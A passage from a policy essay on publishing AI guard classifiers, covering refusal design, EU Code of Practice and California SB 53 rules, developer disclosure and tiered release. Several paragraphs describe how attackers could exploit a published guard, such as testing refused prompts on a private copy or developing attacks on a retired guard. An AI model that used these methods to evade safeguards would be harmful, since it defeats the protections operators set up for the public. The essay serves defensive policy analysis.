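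The main drawback of generic refusals is that they confuse honest users. A nurse who asks a harmless question can't tell whether the guard flagged a word by mistake or the main model refuses to discuss the subject, so she doesn't know what to change or report. The operator could log the reason for each refusal so that staff who handle complaints can see it.

Uniform refusals work less well when the operator uses a public guard unchanged, because an attacker can run a refused prompt through a private copy. If the copy flags the prompt at the usual threshold, the guard probably caused the refusal. They are therefore more useful alongside private training or a private second guard.

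### What the EU and California require

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, completed in July 2025. Providers can voluntarily follow the Code to help comply with the EU's AI Act, but the Commission doesn't treat this as conclusive evidence of compliance. The chapter applies only to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. Its chairs assumed during drafting that it would cover about 5 to 15 companies.

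A provider that signs the Code must use safeguards that can withstand deliberate attack, and choose them with its release strategy in mind. The chapter's examples include filtering the model's inputs and outputs, initially withholding its weights, and "offering tools for other actors to use" to reduce the risks from the model. A published guard could be such a tool, so the Code seems to allow a developer to publish one guard and keep another private.

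The provider must send the EU's AI Office a report that describes all its safety measures and their limitations, redacting only what national security law requires. If the public also needs the information to assess or reduce systemic risk, the provider publishes a summary, which may leave out details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. The AI Office can therefore learn about weaknesses in a guard that the provider withholds from attackers and independent researchers. A thief would value a collection of such reports, and the Code allows providers to submit them through a secure channel.

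The provider must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the main model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similar to one already judged safe. Evaluators could compare that version with the ordinary one to see how much the safeguards help, but the Code doesn't require the provider to give them the guard itself. The provider can delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the systemic risk. An unrepaired jailbreak might qualify.

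California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a 2025 law, covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they reduce catastrophic risks, use outside assessors and protect unreleased model weights.

SB 53 allows developers to make redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the redacted information for five years. They also must not make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer could therefore keep its guard's threshold secret, but it couldn't exaggerate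 the guard's protection against weapons requests.

Neither SB 53's disclosure rules nor the Code's commitments on safeguards, security and reporting specifically mention guard weights. California defines a "model weight" as a parameter of a frontier model, and the Code's security commitment protects general-purpose models with systemic risk. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token. At that rate, a 3-billion-parameter guard such as Shieldstral would need about 5.6 quadrillion tokens of text to reach California's threshold for a frontier model, far more than any developer uses.

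The answer is less clear for a guard built from a very large general model, because California also counts the computing used to train that model. But a frontier model must also be "designed for generality of output", and a guard that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" arguably isn't. So the rules on protecting weights would not cover most guards. A provider that has signed the Code still has reason to protect its guard, because a thief with a copy might find it easier to defeat safeguards that are supposed to withstand attack.

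### What developers choose to disclose

Developers also keep secrets for reasons other than security. The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of the December 2025 index of AI company disclosure from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gives Anthropic a point on only 3 of the first 18 questions, which cover the data used to build its main models. On 11 of the other 15, Anthropic said the information was proprietary, usually citing competition and intellectual property. On licensed data, it added that naming its sources wouldn't necessarily make development more responsible.

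These scores don't measure openness about guards. Anthropic has been fairly open about its guards, publishing papers on how it trains them and how well they resist attack, though it withholds their weights. But the answers do show that a company can have commercial reasons for secrecy, as Swire argued about disclosure in general. When a developer won't discuss its guard, outsiders may be unable to tell whether it is protecting the public or its market position. SB 53 requires developers to justify redactions, which could help when a developer removes information about a guard from a document the law requires it to publish.

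### Tiered release

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose common standards that would tie how widely developers share a model to how well they have shown that release is safe. Most models might remain open to everyone. Models above a risk threshold but with clear scientific value might go only to verified researchers, and some might be too dangerous for any form of open release.

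Developers currently make release decisions for themselves. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an opinion piece by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, describes how OpenAI prepared to release gpt-oss in 2025. OpenAI trained the model to perform malicious tasks, then concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models without presenting comparable tests.

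Both proposals concern main models, and their tiers would need changing for guards, because greater capability can make a main model more harmful in the wrong hands but mostly makes a guard a better filter. Guard tiers would have to depend on what the guard protects and how closely the published version resembles one in use. A filter for insults on a hobby forum could be open to everyone even if people sometimes got past it. A classifier that keeps a powerful model from helping with biological weapons might go only to vetted testers, while the developer published a guard that resembles it less for everyone else.

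Verified access would also be harder to justify for guards that many small companies need. A researcher can study a restricted model in a sandbox, but a forum has to run its filter on every post. If the developer gave the weights to thousands of verified companies, a leak would be very likely. If the developer screened their texts on its own servers instead, the companies would lose the privacy and control that make a downloadable guard attractive.

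OpenAI's test of gpt-oss suggests a check for guard models. Before publishing one, a developer could measure how much a copy helps testers attack the developer's own production system. If it helped a lot, the developer could make the new guard and the production guard less alike, or restrict access to the new one. The result wouldn't apply to other companies' services, some of which might run a guard much closer to the published one.

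The right tier could also change over time. A developer could publish a guard after retiring it, so that researchers could study its failures without access to the current guard. This would be safest if the current guard used a different base model and training data. If it were only a retrained version of the old one, attackers could use the old guard to develop attacks that might also work on the current one.
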